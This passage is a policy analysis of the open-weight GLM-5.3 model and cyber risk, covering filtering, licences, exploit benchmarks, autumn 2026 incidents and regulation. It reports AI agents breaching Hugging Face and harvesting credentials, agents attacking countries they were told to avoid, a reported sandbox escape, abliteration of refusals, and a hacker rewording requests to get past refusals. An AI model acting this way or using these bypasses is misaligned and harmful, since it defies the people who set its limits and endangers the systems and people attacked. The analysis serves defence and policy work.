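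Other studies of filtering have had mixed results. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering is most durable when developers remove a whole field of science or engineering. It has worked less well for narrow scientific topics and for general tendencies such as toxicity. OpenAI found one version of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how much computing power they used to filter it, so it is hard to tell why some attempts worked and others failed.

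Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering training data can limit offensive hacking without harming defensive work. There are good reasons to doubt that it can. A program that copies a 200-byte message into a 100-byte block of memory has a flaw that an attacker may be able to exploit. A model that learns from any text how to avoid this mistake also learns what to look for in other people's code. Bug reports, security patches and debugger manuals are useful for attack and defense in the same way, and a good programming model needs all of them.

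Filtering errors would also do more damage in this field. If a million documents in a collection of a billion taught people how to write exploits, a filter that caught 95 per cent of them and wrongly removed 5 per cent of the rest would leave 50,000 dangerous documents and discard about 50 million harmless ones. A developer of a programming model could probably accept losing that much text about viruses and toxins, but would be much less willing to lose text about memory, networks and operating systems, where most of a cyber filter's mistakes would fall.

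GLM-5.3 gained its extra hacking ability in post-training, which suggests a further problem with filtering pretraining data. Filtering removes facts, but a model that practises on real programs can learn by trial and error how to exploit them, and it can read the relevant manuals as it works. A developer might filter the data carefully and then restore much of the ability by training the model to be a better programmer. Someone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro might also use similar training to restore the exploit-writing ability that Moonshot reduced.

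### Filters that an operator can add

An operator can also put a separate classifier around the model. Mistral's Shieldstral is a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against rules written in ordinary language, according to The Next Web. Mistral claims it performs as well as models seven times its size. Written rules are convenient because organisations need different ones. A hospital might block all requests for exploit code, while a security company might block only requests to attack systems outside a list of approved targets.

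The operator would normally place the classifier in a gateway, a program that receives every request before the model does and every answer before the user does. This constrains employees and customers who can reach the model only through the gateway, but not an administrator who can send requests straight to the server or a criminal who never installs the gateway. A classifier may also miss an attack that an agent carries out in hundreds of small steps, because individual steps such as listing files or opening a connection look like ordinary maintenance.

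A developer deciding whether to publish weights should therefore not count on Shieldstral to reduce the danger from hostile self-hosters. Such filters can still reduce misuse by hosting companies' customers, who probably outnumber the people with enough hardware to run GLM-5.3 themselves, so it matters a lot whether hosting companies use them.

### The GLM-5.3 licence

Z.ai has some influence over hosting companies through the model's licence. It released GLM-5.2 and earlier models under the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with them. GLM-5.3 has its own licence, which the Italian firm noze's second article on the model describes as almost the same as MIT's, with one added condition. The licence lets people run, alter, fine-tune and sell the model.

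Z.ai requires some large companies to pass its security review before they use GLM-5.3, or anything derived from it, for any commercial purpose. The requirement applies to any company that runs a "Model as a Service" business and whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeds $10 billion over any 12 consecutive months. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) quotes the clause, under which the review's scope and method "shall be reasonably determined by Z.AI".

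A Model as a Service business lets other people run or fine-tune a model and gives them meaningful control over its inputs, parameters or training data. The definition excludes products that build the model into particular features, and services that only pass requests to a model that someone else hosts.

The threshold counts all of a company's revenue, however little of it comes from AI. A cloud company with sales of $40 billion has to pass the review even if it earns only $5 million from hosting GLM-5.3, while a specialist host with sales of $500 million does not, even if it serves far more people. Read literally, the clause also covers a large cloud company that hosts other models and wants GLM-5.3 only for its own programmers. Two affiliated companies with $6 billion each would together exceed the threshold, but the English text doesn't define "affiliates". Brand and Lambert note that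 the Chinese text uses a term defined in Chinese law.

The clause is poorly targeted as a safety measure. It requires review for the largest cloud companies, which already employ big security teams, but not for smaller hosts, whose safeguards probably vary more. It also doesn't list any safeguards that a host must have. The clause may also have a commercial purpose, since it gives Z.ai a say over its largest potential competitors in hosting the model. Other Chinese developers have tightened their terms too. Kimi K3's licence requires a commercial agreement from companies that offer to run or fine-tune the model for others. MiniMax M3's licence requires one above a revenue threshold and prohibits certain uses.

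Z.ai could realistically enforce its condition against a large cloud company, which advertises the models it hosts and has money to lose in court. Internal use would be harder to detect. A criminal group that already breaks hacking laws has little reason to obey a licence. The licence for GLM-130B, an older model in the series, went further and banned all commercial, military and illegal use, according to the copy in ScanCode LicenseDB. Such a ban gives a developer grounds to sue once it learns of misuse, but doesn't help it discover the misuse.

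### Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2

Some operators have good reasons to want fewer restrictions. In July 2026, Hugging Face had to investigate an intrusion into its systems by AI agents. When it published its account on 16 July, it did not know whose agents they were. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that they were its own models, which had been taking part in an evaluation.

The agents got in through a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's processing machines, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). They then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion. Staff then had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events.

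The investigators first tried hosted models, which DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The provider's safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and exploit code. The safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, since both may submit the same text.

Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. Analysis agents using the model reconstructed the sequence of events and identified the credentials the intruder had touched. They also extracted indicators of compromise, traces that help defenders recognise the same intruder elsewhere, and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company said this took hours instead of days. Self-hosting also kept the attack data, including the credentials in it, within the company.

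CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* credits GLM-5.2 with helping to contain the attack, but Hugging Face says it used the model only to analyse the attack afterwards. Hugging Face doesn't identify the model that detected the intrusion or give an error rate for GLM-5.2's work. The case is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model without a provider's filters, but weaker evidence for publishing stronger models quickly, because GLM-5.2 was already good enough for the job and reading a log is a different skill from writing an exploit.

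OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which lets approved defenders use more of its models' cyber abilities. This can prevent blocked requests if approval comes before the emergency. But the defender still has to send its logs, and any passwords in them, to another company. Hugging Face advises other organisations to have a capable self-hosted model vetted and ready in advance. It adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

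Clem Delangue, who leads Hugging Face, went further, saying that all defenders need more powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones, and that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, whose tests had found no refusals from GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks, called this overstated, The Next Web reported. He said the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A hospital, for example, cannot adapt within a week the way a ransomware group can.

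Hugging Face, which depends on open models for its business, had the engineers and servers to set up a very large model during an emergency. Few hospitals have either, so Delangue's argument applies to them only if a contractor or hosting company can run the model for them. Papadatos's objection is strongest for the ability to write exploits, which helps an attacker as soon as the weights are public but helps a hospital only after someone has fixed the flaws and installed the updates. The objection is weaker for a model that analyses logs well but is poor at attacking software, if developers can make one.

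### Running the model responsibly

An organisation that follows Hugging Face's advice takes on work that the provider does for users of a hosted service. According to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, Mazin Gilbert, executive director of the Agentic AI Foundation, says a business is responsible for the security of any system it deploys, whether the model is open or closed. The model card for *GLM-5.3* explains how to run the model but gives no advice on running it safely.

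A software company might want six security specialists to search its own code with GLM-5.3. It should isolate the model's agents on machines with no connection to its live systems, and allow internet access only to the few sites the work requires. These restrictions also protect outsiders, because an agent looking for flaws might otherwise attack a system the company doesn't own. Given the reported escape of Kimi K3, staff should test the barrier themselves before relying on it.

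The company should also give each agent only the access its task requires (least privilege). An agent that searches code needs a read-only copy of it, a disposable test machine and a folder for results. Any credentials should expire within hours and give access only to these resources. The intruder at Hugging Face moved from one machine to several clusters partly by collecting credentials, and an attacker who hijacked the company's own agent could do the same. The company should limit access even though CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated.

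Logs should link every prompt, command and network connection to the person who started the run and the model revision used. The agent must not be able to edit the logs, and few employees should be able to read them, since they may contain passwords and working exploits. Someone also has to act on what the logs show. After the intrusion, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

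The downloaded weights can't limit hacking to certain people, so the company has to decide who may use the model for it. It can connect two gateways to the same server. The one for ordinary programmers would have a classifier that blocks requests for exploits. The other would have no such filter, but the six specialists using it would be monitored more closely and limited to a written list of systems they have permission to test. A manager should remove people from this group when they change jobs. A company that sells access to outsiders also needs to check their identities and be ready to close their accounts.

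One person should watch for new versions of the model files and the inference software. Security fixes for the software are usually urgent, but a new chat template or set of weights can change how the model behaves, so the company should test it before using it and keep the old version in case it needs to switch back.

The company also needs a plan for when an agent leaves its permitted area or an intruder takes control of it. The plan should name the people who can stop the agents and cancel their credentials at any hour, and explain how to preserve the logs and warn the owners of any outside system involved. Hugging Face also rebuilt the affected machines, brought in outside investigators and told the police. The company should keep a spare copy of the model on separate machines for its investigation, because the servers that normally run the model may no longer be trustworthy.

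## What happened after publication in autumn 2026

In the two months after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August 2026, software maintainers released emergency fixes for programs that run much of the web, and criminals used AI agents to break into hundreds of organisations. The public evidence does not establish that these events were connected to the release, though the timing suggests it. In the best-known attacks, investigators reportedly identified models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Moonshot and xAI, and some reports name no model. Attackers could also have used GLM-5.3 undetected, because investigators can seldom tell which model an attacker ran on private hardware.

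### Lambert's claim and his reassessment

About a month after the release, Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Claude Mythos Preview in April. He pointed to GLM-5.3, which he considered an open model of the same class. He reasoned that if such a model could cripple computer systems, signs of this should have started to appear, but he saw little public evidence of them. He expected security incidents to increase, but as an acceleration of an existing trend.

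A run of disclosures then led some security specialists to call the month "Black October". Sundararajan's *Black October* lists four events between 17 and 21 October. A researcher reported weak keys behind certificates from eMudhra, which could let hackers impersonate websites. The PHP Foundation disclosed two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that most websites use. Attackers compromised a version of LiteLLM, a program that connects other software to language models. GitLab fixed a maximum-severity flaw in its software-development platform.

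On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his claim but was "nervous about it" and noted that he is not a cybersecurity expert. He now thought "fine" was too mild a word for people who had not expected turbulence, because the software industry would have to make expensive changes to how it works. He gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted instability, but still thought others had exaggerated, such as the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had said that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster". Lambert wrote that the chaos had so far mostly affected companies that run large digital products, though that could change.

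GLM-5.3 is an imperfect test of what would have happened if Mythos had leaked in April. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that it matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier, which, counting back from August, was before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Defenders had also spent more than four months using closed models to find and fix flaws by the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. They would have had almost no head start if Mythos had leaked in April.

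### Anthropic's evidence against him

Anthropic's tests provide the strongest evidence that GLM-5.3 is as dangerous as Lambert's critics feared. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic ran each model 410 times on ExploitBench, and that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 12 per cent of attempts and Mythos Preview in 14 per cent. The gap is smaller than its standard error of about 2.3 points, so this test cannot distinguish the two models' success rates.

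GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program's execution in 4 of 100 tasks on Anthropic's internal exploit benchmark, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in none. The comparison with GLM-5.2 matters most for marginal risk. Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to find unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, in wireless and graphics drivers, and in network devices. They then weakened its refusals by editing its weights, a technique called abliteration, and the altered model still performed most ordinary tasks.

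People who expect serious harm can also reply that Lambert looked too early. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #84* describes the fear of a period when many flaws are widely known and nobody can patch them efficiently. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *The Hackening* (2026) that many people at a small conference in October expected the internet to become severely hostile within six to 12 months. Two months of incidents are not enough to judge a forecast of that length.

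### Epoch AI's Firefox experiment

Epoch AI found similar abilities in GLM-5.3 when it studied the patch gap in Firefox. As KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) explains, Mozilla publishes security fixes in the browser's source code before it ships the update, and labels them as ordinary improvements. Epoch asked whether GLM-5.3 could recognise the security fixes, work out what they repaired, and attack the version people were still using.

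For each Firefox version, the model received the browser, a few simple tools and the information public on release day. One opening instruction told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users. It then chose the flaws and built the attack within a 48-hour limit, without further human help.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 compromised all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. In each case, it built a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker. The visitor only had to open the page. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

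Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The team spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work in total, including building a realistic offline test environment and running preliminary tests. An attacker starting from nothing would also need some set-up, so a first exploit would cost somewhere between the two figures.

The six successes are also less independent than they look. Every attack on the most recent versions of Firefox combined a flaw from the patch gap with the same unpublished flaw, which the model used to get past the browser's other protections. Epoch reported this second flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. Attacks on later versions should therefore be harder, at least until somebody finds a replacement.

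Epoch spent around $100,000 on similar attacks against Google Chrome, and none succeeded. Epoch does not treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better prompts or a stronger open model might do more. Anthropic had some success with the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, which combined two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, into an exploit. This took 20 minutes of human attention, eight hours of model time and $20.40. Its task was easier because Anthropic's staff chose the flaws and supplied public information about the Chrome one, whereas GLM-5.3 had to work out for itself how to break in during the Firefox experiment.

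Epoch paid to use GLM-5.3 through hosting companies, including Z.ai, and none of them blocked Epoch's requests. The team had described the work as a security exercise, and a criminal could have done the same. The experiment is good evidence of what GLM-5.3 can do, but weaker evidence of what publishing the weights added, because an attacker could have tried the same thing on a hosted service. Self-hosting would mainly have let the attacker avoid leaving records with a provider.

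Someone with the finished exploit would still have to get people using a vulnerable version to open the malicious page, avoid detection, and find a use for the stolen files. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* makes a similar point about attacks on flaws that already have fixes, but adds that writing the exploit used to be the step most limited by scarce expertise. In that study, Mythos Preview built working exploits from eight of 18 Firefox patches. The result is not directly comparable with Epoch's six out of six, because Epoch's model could choose the most promising fix for each version and only had to read a file, while Mythos Preview had to run its own code.

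### The PHP flaws

The disclosure of two flaws in PHP caused the most alarm in October. The flaws could let an attacker take over the server, and about 70 per cent of websites whose server-side language is known use PHP. The security firm Calif found them using OpenAI's models, while Wiz, which Google owns, used Google's. Researchers had suspected since 2004 that such an attack was possible but could not make one work.

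The maintainers planned to release the fixes on 21 October, but details leaked hours earlier. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) reports that Amazon's decoy servers had recorded attempts to exploit the flaws four days before the disclosure. Nobody has publicly said which AI model, if any, those attackers used. The attackers may have learned of the flaws from a leak or found them independently. Mowshowitz reports that Dan Lorenc, whose company helped test the fixes, says his team rediscovered the problem in one night with a frontier model and a simple prompt.

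Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, detected millions of attempts after the announcement. But Hacktron's *php2shell* found no convincing public evidence of successful attacks on a large scale. As of 26 October, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, did not list either flaw in its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities.

Hacktron, a security company, tested one possible reason. It gave five models an exploit that worked on one PHP server and asked them to adapt it to a differently configured one.

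| Model | Result | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (closed) | Succeeded | 3 h 28 min | $100.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | Succeeded | 6 h 10 min | $131 |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | Worked only on a local copy | Over 20 h | $26.39 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open) | Failed at the first step | Over 20 h | $4.15 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Failed at the first step | Over 18 h | $119.94 |

If most criminals can freely use only open models, this difference could help explain why so few PHP attacks succeeded. The evidence is thin, with one target and apparently one run per model. GLM-5.3 came close, and an attacker could have run it nearly four times for the price of Mythos's successful run. Hacktron also suggests a simpler explanation, that criminals risk prison and find most stolen data hard to sell.

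### Which models the attackers used

Three days after GLM-5.3's weights came out, an attacker used hundreds of AI agents to exploit flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild* counts 440 compromised installations in 48 countries, and Help Net Security's *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (2026) reports that 204 of the victims were in education. The attacker started with an empty workspace and made the first break-in within four hours. At one point, the agents compromised 11 organisations in 26 seconds.

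GreyNoise attributes the campaign to a DeepSeek model running in OpenAI's Codex harness. Ezra and Zhang call the model open-weight, but the attacker may have used a hosted copy, since companies also sell access to DeepSeek's models. Key4biz's *Cyberattacchi con agenti AI* reports that the investigators had linked the attacker's internet address to malicious activity since early July, so the attacker was probably active well before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

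A person still directed the campaign. Clubic's *Assisté par des centaines d'agents IA* reports that the attacker set the goals and limits, and that attacks on several breached organisations paused for days because the attacker gave no new instructions. But the agents attacked organisations in some of the 28 countries the attacker had told them to avoid.

Criminals had run partly automated campaigns before. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker with little evident skill who breached at least 14 companies using two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Together the models flagged ten requests in more than 1,000 sessions, and the hacker got past each objection by rewording the request. Uren argued in June that open models such as Qwen 3.6 could already do the same. If he is right, GLM-5.3 adds little to routine break-ins and matters more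 for attacks that need a new exploit.

Attribution is less complete for the other incidents. The Mother Jones article *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026) relays a report on attacks against Latin American financial institutions, in which hackers persuaded the models that they were in a harmless test.

| Incident | AI involvement reported | Account |
|---|---|---|
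| Attacks on 400 Latin American financial institutions | Models from Anthropic, Moonshot and xAI | Mother Jones |
| One criminal's break-ins at more than 100 companies | AI agents, model not named | Center for AI Safety |
| Attacks on hundreds of organisations, announced by Microsoft | A tool called ARTEX, underlying model not named | Center for AI Safety |
| Attack on refrigeration systems in French supermarkets | Speculation only | Center for AI Safety |
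| Compromise of LiteLLM | No model named | Sundararajan |
| Security incident at Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange | No model named | Lambert |

The public record probably overstates the share of attacks that use closed models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that Anthropic can search its own logs and has banned and reported accounts for misuse. Nobody has equivalent logs for a self-hosted model. Investigators learned about the hacker in Uren's case from the working files he had left on a compromised machine.

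Suppose investigators identify the model in one in ten attacks that use self-hosted weights. If criminals had used GLM-5.3 in 20 attacks, there would still be a 12 per cent chance that nobody had identified it in any of them. With ten attacks, the chance would be 35 per cent.

### Flaws found, flaws exploited and damage done

People are finding more flaws. Mother Jones reports that, by Epoch's count, some of the largest technology companies and open-source projects together used to report a couple of dozen serious vulnerabilities a month and now typically report about 600. Google's threat researchers found that the monthly rate of public disclosures doubled during 2026.

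Much of this increase came before GLM-5.3. *Microsoft Patch Tuesday July 2026* (Ullrich, 2026) reports that Microsoft's July update fixed 622 flaws. The October update fixed more than 1,400, many of which researchers apparently found with Claude. These totals do not measure harm, because reporting and fixing a flaw can leave users safer.

Far fewer flaws are known to have been used in attacks. When Microsoft released the July update, attackers had already exploited two of the 622 flaws. Counting attempted attacks is a poor substitute for counting exploited flaws, because one automated scanner can probe thousands of websites without breaking into any. Attackers were also exploiting a serious WordPress flaw that month, according to Ullrich's *WordPress Exploitation Underway (CVE-2026-63030)* (2026), so widespread attacks on websites did not begin with GLM-5.3's release either.

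Damage is even harder to measure. In the PaperCut campaign, the attacker collected credentials from 280 victims but gained administrator control of the wider network at only 12 organisations. GreyNoise could not tell whether data theft or ransomware would follow. In the PHP case, several governments took websites offline as a precaution, which did some harm even if nobody attacked those sites.

### Why a before-and-after comparison fails

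If the number of serious attacks doubled between July and October, GLM-5.3 would be only one possible cause. Closed models improved over the same period. Kumari's *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* describes an Anthropic model that combined flaws into attacks on both browsers and on Android. Moonshot also released Kimi K3's weights in late July, so attackers gained two strong open models about a month apart.

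Defenders were also using AI, which could hide some of the harm from a release. Google patched 62 Chrome flaws that Anthropic had reported. In November, OpenAI said its new cybersecurity model had found 948 potential problems in the Linux kernel (Fernholz, *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*). Investigators may also have started looking harder for signs of AI, which would make AI-assisted attacks seem to increase even if their number stayed the same. Some harm takes months to appear, for instance when a thief sells stolen passwords to a ransomware group.

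The effect of the delay is even harder to detect, because it is the difference between publishing on 28 August and publishing on 14 August. If the weights lead to ten extra serious attacks a month, a two-week delay would prevent about five. But if there are normally 100 such attacks a month and they happen independently, the monthly total typically varies by about ten in either direction by chance, so a reduction of five would be too small to detect.

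### Incident data that would help

Better records of individual attacks could separate some of these explanations.

| Possible explanation | What would support it | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3's weights enabled new attacks | Captured servers contain GLM-5.3, and older open models fail to repeat the attack | Hashes of recovered model files, agent logs and repeat tests |
| Closed models drove the increase | Providers find accounts whose activity matches the attacks | Misuse records with dates, shared with investigators |
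| People found more flaws, but attackers did not use more | Disclosures rise faster than confirmed exploitation | Dates of disclosure, fix and first successful attack |
| Defenders' use of AI hid some of the harm | Attacks fail more often where defenders patched early | Installation dates and failed attacks |
| Investigators reported more of what was already happening | The increase disappears among organisations that recorded attacks the same way throughout | Records from a fixed group of organisations |
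| Most of the damage is still to come | Losses follow months after the first break-in | Dates of entry, theft and disruption, with the cost |

Investigators should also report how many attacks they examined without identifying the model used, so that readers can judge a finding that none involved GLM-5.3. If investigators examined 50 attacks and identified the model in only five, GLM-5.3 could have been used in any of the other 45.

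An analyst could estimate what the delay achieved by taking the flaws that maintainers fixed and users patched between 14 and 28 August, then testing which of them GLM-5.3 can exploit but GLM-5.2 can't. The number of machines that received those fixes during those two weeks would be an upper limit on how many the delay protected from new exploits. Z.ai could make this estimate possible by adding the date of each fix to its disclosure ledger.

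## Rules on publishing weights, and proposals to change them

Z.ai presented its two-week delay in publishing GLM-5.3 as its own decision. No general law in the United States, the European Union or China requires developers to wait a set time before publishing weights. Some authorities can demand tests or disclosures before publication, and some can fine a developer or restrict a model's use afterwards, but none can recall copies people have already downloaded.

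| Jurisdiction | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Voluntary testing of some closed models, with open-weight models exempt | Limits on government use and on trade with the developer |
| California | Large developers must publish a safety framework and, by release, a summary of their risk assessments | The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
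| European Union | Developers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission, test the model and reduce the risks | The Commission can demand information, test the model, require its withdrawal and impose fines |
| China | Security assessment and registration of some services offered to the public | Regulators can order a provider to correct or suspend a service |

### Washington's voluntary tests

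In early June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Earlier drafts allowed 90 days, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. The order rules out treating the programme as mandatory or as licensing. It directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency and other agencies to develop classified benchmarks for identifying models with advanced hacking ability.

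David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, wrote that the order was meant for models that represent a "meaningful step-change" in cyber capability, such as Mythos. Whether GLM-5.3 would count depends on the baseline, because it trailed the best closed models but was a large step beyond any model people could download.

Officials described the resulting framework to AI companies at a private meeting on 4 August. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), citing people familiar with the framework, reports that it asks only the makers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability to submit them for testing. Chinese open-weight models are also exempt, according to *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* (The Straits Times). However, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell,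 2026) reports that officials told the industry they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

Almost everything known about the framework comes from such accounts, because the White House did not plan to publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the text explicitly rules out restrictions on open models once developers have released them. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covers, who is allowed to read it, and whether developers in the programme could share their models with other governments. A developer of open weights that wanted to meet the same standard voluntarily would have trouble finding out what it is, because the framework is unpublished and the benchmarks are classified.

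Although the programme is voluntary, developers of closed models are under pressure to take part. Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, especially if safety problems emerged later, and OpenAI held back its latest models while officials finished the framework. Developers of open-weight models face no such pressure, even though their releases can't be reversed. The exemption has a practical reason: the government has little to offer a Chinese company in return for cooperating. A source told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to stay in Washington's "good graces", which China doesn't care about.

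A 30-day review period would have been long enough to assess GLM-5.3 if the work had taken about as long as CAISI's 22-day assessment of GLM-5.2. If the period had started with the announcement, Z.ai could have published the weights on 13 September, 16 days later than it did. If Z.ai had given testers the model in mid-July, they could have finished before the announcement, and the review need not have delayed the release.

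### Export controls and the letter to Anthropic

The government has a stronger tool, export controls, which it used on closed models about ten days after Trump signed the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person, even one inside the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

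*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that officials acted after Amazon told them about a jailbreak in Fable 5 that might help people carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak also affected models that had been on sale for months. A second letter on 26 June readmitted selected partners. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July with extra safeguards.

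The letter worked because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled. If the company had published the weights a week earlier, Commerce could have stopped it from distributing more copies, but could not have stopped people from using copies they had already downloaded. The method also has a drawback for closed models, which is that the decisions can be private. Commerce never published the letter, and Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, warns that such decisions can accumulate and function as a rule that nobody debated.

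Export law has so far been lenient toward published weights. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that in January 2025 the Commerce Department introduced controls on the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but exempted weights that a developer had published. Reddie says it remains unsettled how the department's powers apply to AI models in practice.

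It is unclear whether the Commerce Department could send an American developer a letter just before a planned publication. Uploading weights to a public site gives them to foreign persons, so the letter might apply. The developer could answer that published material is outside the export rules and that the letter blocks speech.

The Commerce Department has even less power over a Chinese developer. In January 2025 it put Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, on its Entity List. The listing restricts what others may send the company without a licence, but it doesn't stop Americans from downloading what Z.ai publishes.

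### Congress

Lawmakers have proposed both tougher government powers and more support for open models. A House bill introduced in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A Senate draft in September would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

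A power to block the release of open weights can work if the government uses it before the upload. After the upload, a power to shut the model down can close hosted services, but it can't stop people from running copies on private machines.

Representative Gabe Evans's Open-Source AI Leadership Act would promote qualified American open models and require regular public announcements about the risks of models from foreign adversaries. Congress advanced the bill in early September, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls this a double standard. The criticism has some merit on safety grounds, because an American model that writes exploits well is as useful to a criminal as a Chinese one. None of the provisions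 described in these reports would require American developers to test their weights or delay publishing them.

In November, the two House committees that had questioned DoorDash published their findings on Chinese models, with 12 recommendations. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the main ones would keep Chinese models out of federal systems and federal contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from spending the money on them.

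These rules govern how models are used, and a government can enforce them on its own agencies and contractors. They would protect a water company from a hidden backdoor in GLM-5.3, if there is one, but not from a criminal who uses GLM-5.3 to attack it. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) says that the committees' account of the specific security risks seems vague, and that their best recommendation is to build up American open models. Commercial demand for open models is strong. In August, 60 per cent of American token requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

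Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, so the next Congress may choose differently. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a rewrite of another bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would expand safety incident reporting and override only state laws weaker than the bill itself. The bill's Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

### California

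Whether federal law overrides state law matters because California already has a rule that covers published weights. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. By the time they release a new model, which includes letting others copy it, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved.

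The duty applies to new or substantially modified models. If a developer first offers a model as a hosted service, as Z.ai did, it would have to report that day, but it does not appear to need to report again when it publishes the same weights two weeks later. A report written for the hosted version could describe filters and monitoring that don't come with the downloaded weights.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk also fits exploit-writing poorly, because it covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight but not attacks by a person using an exploit the model wrote. And courts may strike down disclosure laws. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, treat California as an early test of whether a state can compel AI companies to disclose such information.

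### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who offers a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Developers normally have to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They are exempt if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish the weights, the architecture and information on using the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

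This exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can designate other models based on their capabilities or reach. The developer must carry out adversarial tests, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. According to the Act's preamble, early notice is especially important for planned open-source releases because complying may be harder after release. But the developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to publish the model.

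A model with strong hacking abilities could fall below the threshold. At six calculations per parameter per token, a model that uses 50 billion of its parameters at a time and trains on 30 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ calculations, just under the threshold. Z.ai's model card does not give the total number of calculations used to train GLM-5.3, so outsiders can't tell from it whether the model exceeds the threshold.

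GLM-5.3 may not qualify for the open-source exemption. The Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences whose restrictions depend on the user's scale, and Z.ai's licence requires some very large companies to pass a security review.

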